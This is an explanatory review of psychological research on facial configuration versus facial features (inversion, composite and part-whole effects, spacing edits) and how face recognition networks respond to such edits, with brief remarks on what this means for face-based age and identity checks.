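# Facial configuration and facial features in vision models, and what they mean for safety filters

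## What separates facial configuration from facial features?

Facial features are the parts of a face, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Facial configuration is how those parts are arranged. People use both to recognise somebody, and psychologists have spent more than half a century trying to separate their effects, mostly by altering photographs of faces and measuring how much worse people recognise them. Researchers now also ask whether vision models rely on the parts or their arrangement when judging a person's identity, age or emotion.

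Three kinds of program matter here. A face recognition network is a neural network trained only to tell whether face images show the same person. An age estimator predicts a person's age from an image of their face. A vision-language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, is a general model that takes images and text and answers in text. Research papers also call it a multimodal large language model.

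Online services use face-checking programs to keep minors away from adult material and impostors out of other people's accounts. If a program relies on a cue that make-up, a sticker or an image editor can change, someone may pass the check without looking any older, or any more like the account's owner, to a human observer.

### Two edits to one face

A facial feature is a single part of a face, such as the nose, considered by itself, including its shape, colour and texture. First-order configuration is the arrangement all faces share, with two eyes above a nose above a mouth. It is enough to show that a picture contains a face, but not to tell one person from another. Second-order configuration, or spacing for short, is the set of distances between the parts, which differ from person to person. These definitions follow Maurer, Le Grand and Mondloch (2002), who also warn that the literature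 has no agreed vocabulary. Some writers use "configural" for spacing alone, and others for any relation among the parts.

The first edit moves Anna's pupils from 60 mm to 66 mm apart. Her eyes keep their shape, colour and texture, and the face keeps its first-order configuration. But changing one distance always changes others. Each eye is now closer to the temple and farther from the bridge of the nose, and if the eyebrows stay where they were, the eyes also shift relative to them. A large enough move even produces a new feature. Maurer and colleagues give the example of a nose that looks broad because the eyes are so far apart. Published experiments often combine several changes. In *Temporal Dynamics of Sensitivity to Second-Order Facial Relations*, every altered face had both a 4 mm change to the eyes and a 2 mm shift of the mouth, so we cannot attribute a response to the eyes alone.

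The second edit puts the eyes back and then replaces them with Beth's. This changes their shape, colour and texture, as intended. Whether it also changes the spacing depends on whether we measure from the centres of the eyes or from their edges. Suppose Anna's eyes are 30 mm wide and Beth's are 26 mm, and the editor centres Beth's eyes where Anna's were. The distance between the pupils is still 60 mm, but the gap between the inner corners has grown from 30 mm to 34 mm. Piepers and Robbins (2012), in *A Review and Clarification of the Terms "holistic," "configural," and "relational"*, make the same point with the example of a yawn, in which the lower lip moves far from the nose while the centre of the mouth hardly moves. They consider it unsettled whether human vision measures from centres or from edges.

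Experimenters try to limit how much swapping features changes the spacing between them. One set of test faces, described in *Processing deficits for familiar and novel faces in patients*, used only replacement eyes and mouths of the same length as the originals. This keeps the corners in place, but a rounder eye of the same length still brings the upper lid nearer to the brow. To remove every such difference, the editor would have to give Beth's eyes the outline of Anna's, and the swap would then change only colour and texture. The shape of a feature is itself a set of short distances, so the line between features and spacing is partly a convention. Spacing usually means the distances between whole parts, with each part treated as a single point. A pasted eye can also leave a visible seam. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face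 configuration*, blended the borders of the swapped parts to hide differences in skin tone and lighting.

Meinhardt-Injac, Persike and colleagues (2015), in *The sensitivity to replacement and displacement of the eyes region*, go further and argue that exchanging the eyes disturbs the relations within a face more than moving them apart does. They made both edits to the same male faces and turned the pictures upside down, which normally reduces viewers' accuracy more with faces than with most objects (the inversion effect). Inversion reduced accuracy more for exchanged eyes and brows than for moved ones. But the difference was small and not statistically significant in either young adults (p = 0.079) or middle-aged ones (p = 0.323), so it is weak evidence for such a strong claim. Their other argument seems stronger. Viewers can judge the distance between two eyes from the eyes alone, but they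 need the rest of the face to judge how high the eyes sit. A program that used only a narrow strip around Anna's eyes could therefore detect a change in the distance between them, so sensitivity to eye distance doesn't prove that a system takes in the whole face.

### Why holistic processing is not sensitivity to spacing

Holistic processing means perceiving a face as a whole, so that one part changes how another looks. The standard demonstration joins the top half of one person's face to the bottom half of another's. The top half then seems to belong to a stranger, and viewers recognise it more slowly and less accurately. Psychologists call this the composite effect, and it weakens when the halves are misaligned. Nothing within the top half has changed, including the distance between the eyes. Holistic processing is therefore something the viewer does, whereas spacing is a property of the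 picture, measurable with a ruler.

Experiments also separate sensitivity to spacing from the composite effect. People find it hard to see differences in spacing in a photographic negative, yet the composite effect survives. Both Maurer and colleagues and *The role of holistic processing* (2011) point to this dissociation. Six-year-olds show a composite effect as large as that of adults but detect spacing changes only slightly better than chance. The result with children is perhaps the weaker evidence, since a spacing test can be too hard for a child for reasons that have little to do with faces.

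Holistic processing may involve the shapes of facial parts as well as their spacing. According to *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?*, people who are good at noticing changed distances in upright faces also tend to be good at noticing changed part shapes, but this link disappears when the faces are upside down. A single mechanism that handles shape and spacing together would explain this.

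Some researchers nevertheless tie holistic processing closely to configuration. In *Face-like holistic Processing in Non-Face Stimuli*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) taught students to sort pentagons with symbols inside them. One set had to be sorted by two distances between the symbols, and the other by which symbols were present. Misaligning the patterns, showing only a part or mixing in a foreign symbol slowed the students on the distance set, but not on the symbol set. So holistic effects can arise without faces when a task forces people to use arrangement, at least among the 20 students in the final analysis. Holistic processing is still not the same as sensitivity to spacing, because Zeng and colleagues got holistic effects from patterns that differed in first-order configuration too.

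Another doubt about the composite effect is that it may show only that one half of a face interferes with the other, not that the viewer sees an undivided face. In *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces*, Cheng and Little (2025) used schematic faces that varied only in eye separation and lip height. These faces produced a composite effect, but the response times fitted a model in which people sometimes processed the two halves in parallel and sometimes one after the other. The response times gave no strong evidence that people pooled the halves into a single whole.

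This complicates the second edit, because if the surrounding face alters how a part looks, a test with Beth's eyes in Anna's face measures more than the perception of eyes. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2009) raise this objection to experiments of this type in *The Part Task of the Part-Spacing Paradigm Is Not a Pure Measurement*.

### From photograph to decision

Face verification means deciding whether two images show the same person. For example, a bank might compare its photograph of Anna with a new one from somebody who claims to be Anna.

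The software first detects the face. *Modeling biological face recognition with deep convolutional neural networks* (van Dyck and Gruber, 2022) distinguishes detection, which separates faces from other objects, from identification, which separates one face from another. The detector returns a box around the face and usually a few landmarks, such as the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.

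The software then aligns the picture by rotating, shifting and rescaling it until the landmarks lie at or near fixed positions, and crops away the rest. This step can transform the first edit. A simple system might align on the eyes alone and always set them 60 pixels apart. In Anna's original photograph, at one pixel per millimetre, the eyes are 60 pixels apart and the mouth is 66 pixels below them. After the edit the eyes are 66 pixels apart, so the system shrinks the whole picture to 60/66 of its size. This puts the eyes back at 60 pixels apart, but the mouth is now only 60 pixels below them. The network therefore receives a face with the original eye spacing, slightly smaller features and a mouth that sits too high. Systems that align on more landmarks distribute the change differently, but they can also alter distances that the editor didn't touch.

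The network then turns the cropped image into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar images get similar lists. Both networks that Strehle and colleagues tested produce 512 numbers per face. Training makes the lists for photographs of the same person more similar and those for different people less similar. No single number has to represent eye distance or lip shape.

To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, the software commonly takes their cosine similarity:

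cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

Here ‖*a*‖ is the length of the list, the square root of *a*₁² + *a*₂² + … + *a*ₙ². The result runs from −1 to 1, and two lists that point in the same direction score 1. Many papers report the cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity.

This example uses embeddings of three invented numbers instead of 512. The bank's photograph of Anna has the embedding (2, 1, 2), the same photograph edited to move her eyes apart has (1, 2, 2), and a photograph of Beth has (−1, 2, 2). Each embedding has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. The cosine similarity between Anna's original and edited photographs is (2 + 2 + 4) / 9, or about 0.89, which gives a cosine distance of 0.11. The similarity between Anna's original photograph and Beth's is (−2 + 2 + 4) / 9, or about 0.44, which gives a distance of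 0.56.

Finally, the software compares the similarity with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, it accepts the edited Anna and rejects Beth. The true match rate is the share of same-person pairs that a system accepts. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold never increases either rate, so a true match rate means little without the false match rate at the same threshold.

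An age estimator may begin with the same detection and alignment, but it outputs an age in years. Its usual error measure is mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between estimated and true age. A vision-language model typically converts the whole picture, background included, into many embeddings and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer. If a user asks whether two photographs show the same woman, it answers in text and gives no similarity score to compare with a threshold.

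### Encoding a cue, depending on it, being fooled through it

The sentence "the model uses eye distance" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

It may mean only that the cue is present in the model's representation. Moving Anna's eyes changed her embedding from (2, 1, 2) to (1, 2, 2), so the embedding reflects something about the edit. Strehle and colleagues tested for this kind of change by measuring the cosine distance between altered versions of one face, without applying a threshold. Because a bigger edit tends to move any embedding further, they also computed the same distance on the raw pixels for comparison.

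A stronger claim is that the model's decision depends on the cue. In the example, the edit did not change the decision, because 0.89 is still well above the threshold of 0.6. At a threshold of 0.9, the same edit would have turned an acceptance into a rejection, so one pair of photographs settles little. A proper test changes the cue in many pairs, changes the rest of each face as little as possible, and measures the effect on the true and false match rates. Van Dyck and Gruber describe work in which networks more sensitive to certain features, such as lip thickness, also identified faces better, but this correlation only suggests dependence and does not establish it. Even if exchanging the eyes flips the decision, the cause could be their colour, their outline, the altered gap between the corners or a seam in the skin.

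The third claim is that somebody can fool the model by changing the cue. The direction of the error matters. To pass as Anna, Beth has to raise her similarity from 0.44 to above 0.6, and lowering Anna's own score by moving Anna's eyes doesn't show whether Beth can do this. The change must also be one that a person can make, on the face or in the image. Even a successful deception doesn't show that the model normally depends on the altered part. A sticker beside the eye might cause the landmarks to be misplaced, so that the network receives a badly aligned crop and the error comes from a step before the embedding.

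## How do people recognise faces?

Six papers published between 1969 and 2001 supplied much of the evidence that the arrangement of facial features matters. The experimenters turned faces upside down, cut them in half, took them apart or slightly rearranged them. Researchers now run versions of these experiments on vision models.

### Upside-down faces

Faces are hard to recognise upside down, but so are many other things that we nearly always see one way up. Yin (1969), in *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, tested whether faces suffer more than the rest. In the first of three experiments, 26 volunteers studied pictures of men's faces, houses, aeroplanes and stick figures in motion for three seconds each. They then saw pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and picked the one they remembered. Each volunteer saw some sets upright throughout and others inverted throughout. Yin reported errors,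 which convert to these percentages of correct choices (guessing would give 50%):

| Pictures | Upright | Inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, photographs | 93% | 64% |
| Houses | 81% | 72% |
| Stick figures in motion | 80% | 73% |
| Aeroplanes | 70% | 68% |
| Faces, line drawings (third experiment) | 85% | 70% |
| Costumed figures (third experiment) | 95% | 91% |

Faces were the easiest material to remember upright and the hardest upside down. Inversion might have affected faces most simply because they were the easiest to begin with, so Yin's third experiment compared them with something easier, drawings of faceless figures in period costume. The 23 students remembered the costumes better than the faces both upright and inverted, but inversion still impaired their memory for the faces more.

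That comparison is less decisive than it looks. Scores for upright costumes were already near the maximum, at 95%, so the test may understate how much inverting costumes impairs memory for them. Inversion doubled errors on faces and raised errors on costumes by about 60%, so the gap is much smaller in relative terms than it looks in the percentage scores.

Yin concluded that inverted faces are hard to recognise partly because people are unfamiliar with upside-down objects in general, and partly because of a special factor that affects only faces. The experiments couldn't show what that factor was. The only clue came from the volunteers, who said they remembered most pictures by some distinguishing detail but faces by a general impression, which they couldn't form when a face was inverted.

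Maurer and colleagues warn against later researchers' practice of treating the inversion effect as a sign that people use configuration. Inversion makes first-order configuration harder to detect, weakens holistic processing and makes differences in spacing harder to see. Under some conditions it also impairs the perception of single features, so an inversion effect alone doesn't show which of these abilities was impaired. The effect may not be special to faces, since dog judges and breeders also lose accuracy when they see photographs of familiar breeds upside down.

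Eleven years after Yin's experiments, Thompson (1980) demonstrated the Thatcher illusion in a two-page paper, *Margaret Thatcher*. Thompson turned the eyes and mouth upside down within a portrait of the British prime minister. The altered portrait looks grotesque when upright but nearly normal when the whole picture is upside down. According to Hachette Learning's *The Thatcher illusion*, Thompson had meant only to shift the parts and rotated them by chance.

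Other experimenters then measured the illusion by asking people how bizarre such faces look at different angles. Maurer and colleagues report that the bizarreness fades as the face turns away from upright, with an abrupt change at around 90 to 120 degrees. By contrast, blackened teeth and whitened eyes look slightly odder as the face turns. This difference is the main reason for thinking that inversion hides relations between parts more than the parts themselves.

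The illusion is poor evidence about spacing, however, because rotating an eye in place leaves its centre where it was and mainly changes its direction relative to the rest of the face. The effect also doesn't require a face. *Thatcher's Britain* (2014) describes strong versions with other pictures, provided that they have a familiar standard arrangement and a usual way up. Viewers who notice nothing wrong may still register the change. In brain scans, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responds more to the altered face than to a normal one even when both are upside down. In the terms used for machines above, the cue is present but the viewer's judgement doesn't depend on it.

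### Halves and parts

*Configurational Information in Face Perception* (Young, Hellawell and Hay, 1987) describes a task in which turning faces upside down helps people identify them, which suggests that inversion does more than make faces harder to see. People had trouble identifying the two familiar faces whose halves formed an upright composite, but this interference disappeared when the composite was upside down. It seems that people can't help combining the halves of an upright face, and that they don't have this difficulty when the face is inverted.

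The composite face effect doesn't require people to know the faces. Young and colleagues also found it with strangers' faces, and Hole (1994) confirmed this with a matching task in *Configurational factors in the perception of unfamiliar faces*. The effect doesn't depend on a horizontal cut either. In *A composite face effect for vertically divided faces*, Quinn (2025) joined left and right halves and found an effect of similar size.

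The composite effect shows the whole face getting in the way of a part. Tanaka and Farah (1993), in *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*, looked for the opposite, a whole that helps. Their students learned names for six faces assembled on a computer. In one kind of question, they saw two noses and had to say which was Larry's. In another, they saw two complete faces that differed only in the nose and had to say which was Larry. The rest of the face was the same in both pictures, so it gave no clue to the right answer. Three experiments, each with 20 students, compared ordinary faces with something else:

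| Experiment | What students had learned | Part alone | Part in the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary faces | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | Scrambled faces | 71% | 64% |
| 2 | Upright faces | 65% | 74% |
| 2 | Inverted faces | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | Faces | 65% | 77% |
| 3 | Houses | 81% | 79% |

The students recognised parts better in a whole face than in isolation only when the face was ordinary and upright. They did about equally well with isolated parts from upright and inverted faces, so the difference between those two conditions came from the benefit of seeing the whole upright face, not from poorer memory for parts.

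Seeing a whole face again may help partly because people remember best when the test resembles what they learned. In another experiment, participants who had learned isolated parts later recognised them less well inside a whole face. But this resemblance can't be the full explanation, because students had also learned the scrambled faces and the houses as wholes, and gained nothing from seeing them whole again.

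Tanaka and Farah described holistic representation as having no internal part structure, like a template. A weaker claim would also explain their results, since students still identified isolated parts better than chance, and did best with eyes. Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) reviewed the evidence and accepted that people process faces holistically, but doubted that they do so with a single, unified template. The spacing between features probably contributes to holistic processing, since Maurer and colleagues note that moving the other features reduces the advantage of seeing a part in a whole face.

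### Moving the eyes and replacing them

None of these experiments isolates spacing. Freire, Lee and Symons (2000) tried to do so by making several versions of a single face, some differing mainly in spacing and others mainly in features. People told the spacing versions apart with 81% accuracy when the faces were upright, but only 55% when they were inverted. Accuracy for the feature versions was 91% upright and 90% inverted. A delay of up to ten seconds between the first face and the test did not change the results, so inversion seems to interfere with perceiving the spacing rather than remembering it.

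This is the clearest separation in the classic literature, but later results are less clear-cut. In *Configural face processing develops more slowly than featural face processing*, Mondloch, Le Grand and Maurer (2002) used the same method with a photograph of a woman they called Jane. They created "sisters" of Jane by moving her eyes and mouth, replacing them, or changing the outline of her face. The 36 adults saw the first face for a fifth of a second, then judged whether a second face was the same. Inversion reduced their accuracy by almost 20 percentage points when the spacing differed, and by about 10 when the features or the outline differed. Mondloch and colleagues suggest that the brief view prevented people from examining features one at a time. They also accept that replacing the mouth slightly changes the distance between mouth and chin, which could add to the loss.

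Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (2001) tested people born with dense cataracts in both eyes, who had no patterned vision until surgery at two to six months of age. More than nine years later, these patients were severely impaired at telling apart faces that differed only in the spacing of their features, but normal with faces that differed only in the shape of their features. Researchers later found that similar patients could judge spacing normally in houses and in monkeys' faces, so they did not have a general problem judging distances.

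People can therefore have one skill without the other, and one of the two needs visual experience very early in life. This doesn't prove that people ordinarily identify each other by spacing. Proving that would require knowing how much spacing differs between real people and whether recognition fails when spacing changes.

### The dispute over distances

The spacing edits in these experiments are often larger than the differences between real faces. Mondloch and colleagues, unusually, expressed theirs in standard deviations of the population. They moved Jane's eyes up or down by 0.95 standard deviations, and closer together or farther apart by 2.60. If eye distance follows a bell curve and Jane started at the average, about one woman in 200 has eyes at least as far apart as Jane's after the edit. Mondloch and colleagues point out that somebody who misses such changes would be unable to tell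 most people apart by spacing. But noticing them doesn't show that somebody can tell most people apart this way, because people who notice a change of 2.60 standard deviations may miss one of half a standard deviation.

*Interattribute distances do not represent the identity of real world faces* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Rossion and colleagues, 2010) measured 515 photographs and concluded that earlier experiments had exaggerated the information in distances between features by 376%. People recognised faces poorly when given only the distances found in real faces, but almost perfectly when given realistic shapes and skin with no help from distances. This is strong evidence against spacing as the main cue to identity, though not against holistic processing, which Rossion has defended at length.

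Stretched photographs raise another problem. In *Effects of geometric distortions on face-recognition performance*, Hole, George and colleagues (2002) found that people recognised familiar faces as well in pictures stretched to twice their normal height as in undistorted ones. Doubling the height of Anna's photograph leaves her eyes 60 pixels apart but moves her mouth from 66 to 132 pixels below them. The ratio of eye spacing to eye-to-mouth distance falls from 0.91 to 0.45, far lower than any living face could have.

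People could still use configuration to recognise stretched faces, because stretching preserves some ratios. If the tip of Anna's nose is 40 pixels below her eyes, the ratio of that distance to the distance from her eyes to her mouth is 0.61 both before and after stretching, since both distances double. People might also notice that the whole picture is stretched and allow for it. Hole and colleagues' results support this kind of explanation. Stretching only the top or bottom half of a face harmed recognition, and people could still recognise faces that were both stretched and blurred, even though blurring removed the fine detail. So the stretching experiments rule out the idea that people rely on stored absolute distances or ratios between width and height, but they don't rule out every use of arrangement.

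Burton, Schweinberger and colleagues (2015) put the wider case in *Arguments against a configural processing account of familiar face recognition*. They complain that supporters of the account rarely specify which distances matter, and they point to changes that harm recognition without moving anything. A photographic negative is a good example. It preserves every distance, yet people recognise negatives badly, partly because the shading and the colour of the skin look wrong. (Since negatives also hide differences in spacing, the example is a little weaker than it seems.)

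In *Reverse engineering the face space*, Abudarham and Yovel (2016) asked people to rate 20 facial features, then altered selected features by measured amounts. Changing some features made a face look like another person, while comparable changes to others did not. Abudarham and Yovel call the features that mattered critical features, and they were the ones in which people could reliably see differences between faces. They included lip thickness, eye shape, eye colour, eyebrow thickness and hair. Eye distance, mouth size and the proportions of the face mattered less. The critical features also varied little between photographs of the same person, which makes them useful for recognising someone from one photograph to another.

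Their result shows which changes affect identity, but not how people perceive them. A viewer might judge lip thickness from the mouth alone, or see thicker lips as altering the whole face. Inversion experiments support the second possibility more than the early results suggested. McKone and Yovel (2009) reviewed 22 studies and found that inversion made it harder to perceive features, by about as much as it did for spacing, when the features differed only in shape and people saw them within a face. Inversion had little effect on features mainly when people could use a simpler cue, such as colour or brightness. That would explain why Freire, Lee and Symons found almost no loss for features while others found a large one. McKone and Yovel conclude that people combine exact shape and spacing in a single perception of an upright face.

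People can, at any rate, manage with either kind of information. Schwaninger, Lobmaier and Collishaw (2002), in *Role of Featural and Configural Information in Familiar and Unfamiliar Face Recognition*, showed 36 students ten faces and later tested them in three groups of 12. One group saw faces cut into ten parts and rearranged. Another saw whole faces so blurred that their separate parts were unrecognisable, and a control group saw faces both blurred and rearranged. The measure was *d′*, which compares how often people say "old" to faces they have seen with how often they say it to new ones:

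*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, and guessing gives 0. Scores were 1.19 for the rearranged faces and 1.67 for the blurred ones, equivalent to about 72% and 80% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer. The score for the control faces was −0.22, no better than guessing. For the faces of fellow students, the scores rose to 2.19 and 2.92, and relative performance on the two kinds of picture did not change significantly. The results for rearranged faces show that people can recognise faces from their features without the usual arrangement. The results for blurred faces are harder to interpret, because blurring preserves the broad pattern of light and dark as well as the distances between features.

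Twelve people per group is also too few to establish that familiarity makes no difference, and other evidence suggests that it does. Megreya and Burton argued in 2006 that if inverting a face forced people to use a different method, those who are good at matching upright faces need not be good at matching inverted ones. For strangers' faces, however, they found correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 between the two skills. Skill at matching upright strangers' faces had almost no correlation (0.01) with accuracy at recognising upright familiar faces. They concluded that people compare photographs of strangers largely as images, feature by feature. Tree, Jones and Kramer (2025), in *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks*, returned to this argument and found high correlations between upright and inverted matching in further tasks, including one in which people matched emotions. The dispute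 over configuration may have lasted so long partly because some experimenters tested how people recognise someone they know, while others tested how people compare two pictures.

### Whether the tests measure one ability

Psychologists have used the inversion, part-whole and composite effects as interchangeable measures of holistic processing. If they are, people who show one effect strongly should tend to show the others strongly too. In *Task-specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2026) gave all three tests to 202 young adults (102 White British and 100 Malaysian Chinese). Each group saw faces of its own ethnicity. Participants also took the Cambridge Face Memory Test and a version of it that uses cars. In the face test, people learn six faces and later pick them out from others in new views and lighting.

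All three effects appeared in the group averages. Inverting the faces reduced accuracy from 79% to 54%, in a task where guessing gives 33%. People recognised 78% of parts shown within a whole face and 68% of parts shown alone. When two top halves were the same, people correctly said so 74% of the time if the bottom halves were aligned with them and 81% of the time if they were misaligned.

Individuals, however, did not line up in the same way on each test:

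| Effect | Correlation with face memory | Correlation with the composite effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Part-whole | 0.31 | −0.12 |
| Composite | 0.08 | – |

The first two correlations with face memory hardly changed when Leong and colleagues controlled for car memory, so they don't simply reflect a good memory for pictures. But they are modest, since a correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation between people. The inversion and part-whole effects also correlated only weakly with each other, at 0.19.

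Noisy measurement alone does not explain why the composite effect failed to correlate with face memory. The composite test's reliability was low, at 0.44 in the British group and 0.66 in the Malaysian Chinese group, where 1 is perfect. But the usual correction, which divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, raises the correlation to only about 0.14 and 0.09 in the two groups. For the part-whole effect, whose reliability was no better in the British group, the corrected correlations with face memory are about 0.55 and 0.36.

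Leong and colleagues also ran a factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that could explain the correlations. One factor combined face memory with the inversion and part-whole effects. The other consisted almost entirely of the composite effect. They interpret this as two mechanisms of holistic processing, but a factor tied to a single test could just as well reflect something peculiar to that test, so the plain correlations are better evidence. One plausible reading, which Leong and colleagues discuss, is that the part-whole test measures how much people gain from combining features, while the composite test measures how much difficulty they have in not combining them.

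### When two faces look alike

Recent data on similarity seem at first to show that proportions matter after all. In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) collected judgements to train a program that rates facial similarity as people do. They showed 78 people a reference photograph with two edited versions and asked which version looked more like the original. Each version differed from the reference in 3 to 15 of 20 attributes, and the edited faces covered the same range of values as real ones, which avoids the exaggerated distances of earlier experiments. The final data contain 8,880 judgements of 480 sets of pictures, excluding sets on which people were closely divided.

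They then fitted a statistical model that adds up a separate curve for each attribute. Face aspect ratio (how tall and narrow the face is) and forehead height influenced the choices much more than mouth size or lip colour. The weights also depended on the viewer. In a comparison limited to White and Asian participants, people relied more on aspect ratio and forehead height for faces from their own group, and more on skin colour and cheek shape for faces from the other.

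People easily recognise friends in vertically stretched photographs, even though stretching changes the face's aspect ratio. Abudarham and Yovel also found that aspect ratio was one of the proportions less important to identity. The results are compatible because the tasks differ. Both edited faces in a set came from the same photograph, so participants only had to judge which picture had changed less, not identify the person. A viewer can easily notice that a face is longer and still see the same person.

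These data also do not show that spacing matters most, because Huang and colleagues count face shape and hair length as configural attributes along with the distance between the pupils. They also list cheek shape as configural in one place and featural in another. Aspect ratio describes the outline of a face, and someone could change it without moving the eyes, nose or mouth relative to each other.

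### What a fair test of a machine must control

The first concern is the size of the edits. If a network's embedding changes more when Beth's eyes replace Anna's than when Anna's eyes are moved apart, the reason may simply be that the replacement is the bigger change. An experimenter can adjust the two edits until people notice them equally easily in upright faces, and can report the spacing change in standard deviations, as Mondloch and colleagues did. Spacing edits should also stay within the range of real faces, and some feature edits should change shape but not colour or brightness.

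It is just as important to test with different photographs of the same person. Yin's volunteers had to recognise exact copies of pictures they had studied, and on "same" trials Mondloch and colleagues showed one image twice. A program can match two copies of an image even if it cannot recognise faces. With two photographs of one person taken on different days, the experimenter can compare the effect of an edit with the ordinary variation between pictures. The test should also separate people whose photographs were in the training data from people whose photographs were not, since familiarity may change which cues humans use.

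A test of inversion must compare faces with other objects that the model recognises equally well when upright. A network trained almost entirely on upright pictures will probably do worse with anything upside down, as Yin's volunteers did with houses. The test should therefore measure how much more performance drops for faces than for other objects, or for changes in spacing than for changes in features. The experimenter also has to check what reaches the network, because alignment software may turn an inverted face the right way up or fail to find it.

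A composite-face test needs a misaligned version of the same two halves, and a part-whole test needs isolated parts and a set of objects such as houses. Without these controls, a drop in accuracy could come from the join between the halves or from the unusual size of the picture. The effects barely correlate with one another in humans, so a model that shows one may not show the others.

Finally, people and machines have to answer the same question. A cosine similarity is more like the judgements Huang and colleagues collected than like a decision about identity. If stretching Anna's photograph lowers the similarity from 0.95 to 0.80, a person might agree that the picture looks different and still have no doubt that it is Anna. The experimenter needs a threshold, set using photographs of other people, to tell whether the network has made a mistake that a person would not.

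## Do face recognition networks respond more to spacing or to features?

In the most direct test, face recognition networks responded more to spacing. Strehle and colleagues moved or exchanged the eyes and mouths in photographs of women and measured how far each edit shifted the embeddings of two networks. Moving a part shifted the embeddings farther than exchanging it. In other experiments, networks trained on faces responded strongly to changed lips, eyes and eyebrows but weakly to a group of changes that includes eye distance. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the experimenters changed different things and compared the edited faces with different pictures.

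### Moving a mouth and replacing it

Strehle and colleagues began with frontal photographs of 144 women. They edited 48 of the faces and took replacement eyes and mouths from the other 96, with two donors for each edited face. They made 384 pictures, eight of each edited face: eyes closer together or farther apart, mouth higher or lower, eyes from either donor, and mouth from either donor.

They compared these versions with each other, not with the original photograph. Each face gave four "opposite pairs": eyes moved inward and eyes moved outward, high mouth and low mouth, one donor's eyes and the other's, and one donor's mouth and the other's. There were 192 pairs in all. They measured how strongly a network responded by the cosine distance between the two embeddings in a pair. The two networks, an Inception-ResNet and a ResNet, had quite different designs and were trained on different collections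 of faces.

Both networks gave larger distances for spacing than for features. The effect sizes were 0.78 for the Inception-ResNet and 0.81 for the ResNet, which is easy to misread. The statistic is

η² = *F* / (*F* + 47)

where *F* grows with the average difference between spacing and feature pairs, and shrinks as that difference varies more from face to face. (The 47 is the number of faces minus one.) For the Inception-ResNet *F* was 164.73, which gives 164.73 / 211.73, or 0.78. So the figure describes how consistent the difference was. It doesn't show whether the spacing edits moved the embeddings twice as far or only a tenth farther. If the differences follow a bell curve, the effect sizes convert as follows:

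| What Strehle and colleagues compared | Effect size | Faces in 100 for which spacing gave the larger distance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.105 | about 63 |
| Inception-ResNet embeddings | 0.78 | about 97 |
| ResNet embeddings | 0.81 | about 98 |

Moving the mouth had more effect than moving the eyes, but swapping the mouth and swapping the eyes had similar effects. Largely the same pairs differed most in both networks (a correlation of 0.92), so the result doesn't seem to be specific to one design.

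The spacing pairs already differed a little more than the feature pairs as raw pixels. But the distance between embeddings was clearly larger than the distance between pixels for spacing pairs, and about the same for feature pairs. Strehle and colleagues conclude that the networks amplify differences in spacing and leave differences in features unchanged.

### Were the spacing edits simply bigger?

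Strehle and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the images more in the spacing condition than in the feature condition. They explain that matching the number of altered pixels would have made some faces look unnatural. The experimenter adjusted the spacing in each face by eye, with no fixed limit, until the face looked just noticeably different from the original. The size of a feature edit depended on which donors the face had.

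The pairing may also have favoured spacing. One face in a pair had its eyes moved inward and the other had them moved outward, so the two differed by two noticeable steps. When a pair differed in the mouth, the two mouths came from different donors, and some will have looked alike.

The pixel check answers part of this objection. If larger changes to the image explained the whole result, pixel distance should predict embedding distance from pair to pair, but the correlations were only about 0.3 for feature pairs and 0.2 for spacing pairs. However, these low correlations also suggest that pixel distance is a poor measure of how much a face has changed. The two distances also have no common unit, so a cosine distance of 0.05 between lists of pixels is not equivalent to one of 0.05 between embeddings. This makes the claim that the networks left features "unchanged" weak. The relative claim has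 better support, because the gap between spacing and features widened from pixels to embeddings in both networks.

Alignment may have added to the effect, though this is an inference, since Strehle and colleagues don't describe an alignment step. Suppose the software fits Anna's face to a template by five landmarks: the centres of her eyes, the tip of her nose and the corners of her mouth. Her eyes are 60 pixels apart, the tip of her nose is 40 pixels below them, and her mouth is 66 pixels below them and 50 pixels wide. If an editor lowers the mouth by 5 pixels, the best least-squares fit to the template shrinks the whole picture by about 4%. In the aligned picture the mouth is only 1.5 pixels too low, but the nose is 2 pixels too high and the eyes are 57.4 pixels apart, so a local edit has slightly changed the whole picture. Replacing the mouth with another of the same width in the same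 place would not cause these shifts. If the experimenters measured pixels before alignment, they would attribute the extra change to the network.

Despite these doubts, the experiment shows that both networks encode spacing, though not that their decisions depend on it.

### Networks and the features that matter to people

The evidence that networks respond more to features comes from a group in Tel Aviv. In earlier work with people, the group used edited faces to separate critical features, such as lip thickness and hair, from non-critical ones, such as eye distance and nose shape. Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel (2021) then tested networks on the same faces in *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*.

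Researchers trained one network on 300,000 photographs of 1,000 people and compared it with a network of the same design trained to sort photographs of objects into 1,000 categories. On a standard test of face verification, the face-trained network was right 96.5% of the time and the object-trained one 69.8%. People score about 97.5%. The researchers also made two altered versions of a photograph of each of 25 people, one with several critical features replaced and the other with several non-critical features replaced. They compared both versions with a different photograph of the same person.

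The critical and non-critical edits were equally large when measured in pixels. In the face-trained network, however, the critical edits moved the embedding much farther from that of the reference photograph than the non-critical edits did. This difference was significantly smaller in the object-trained network.

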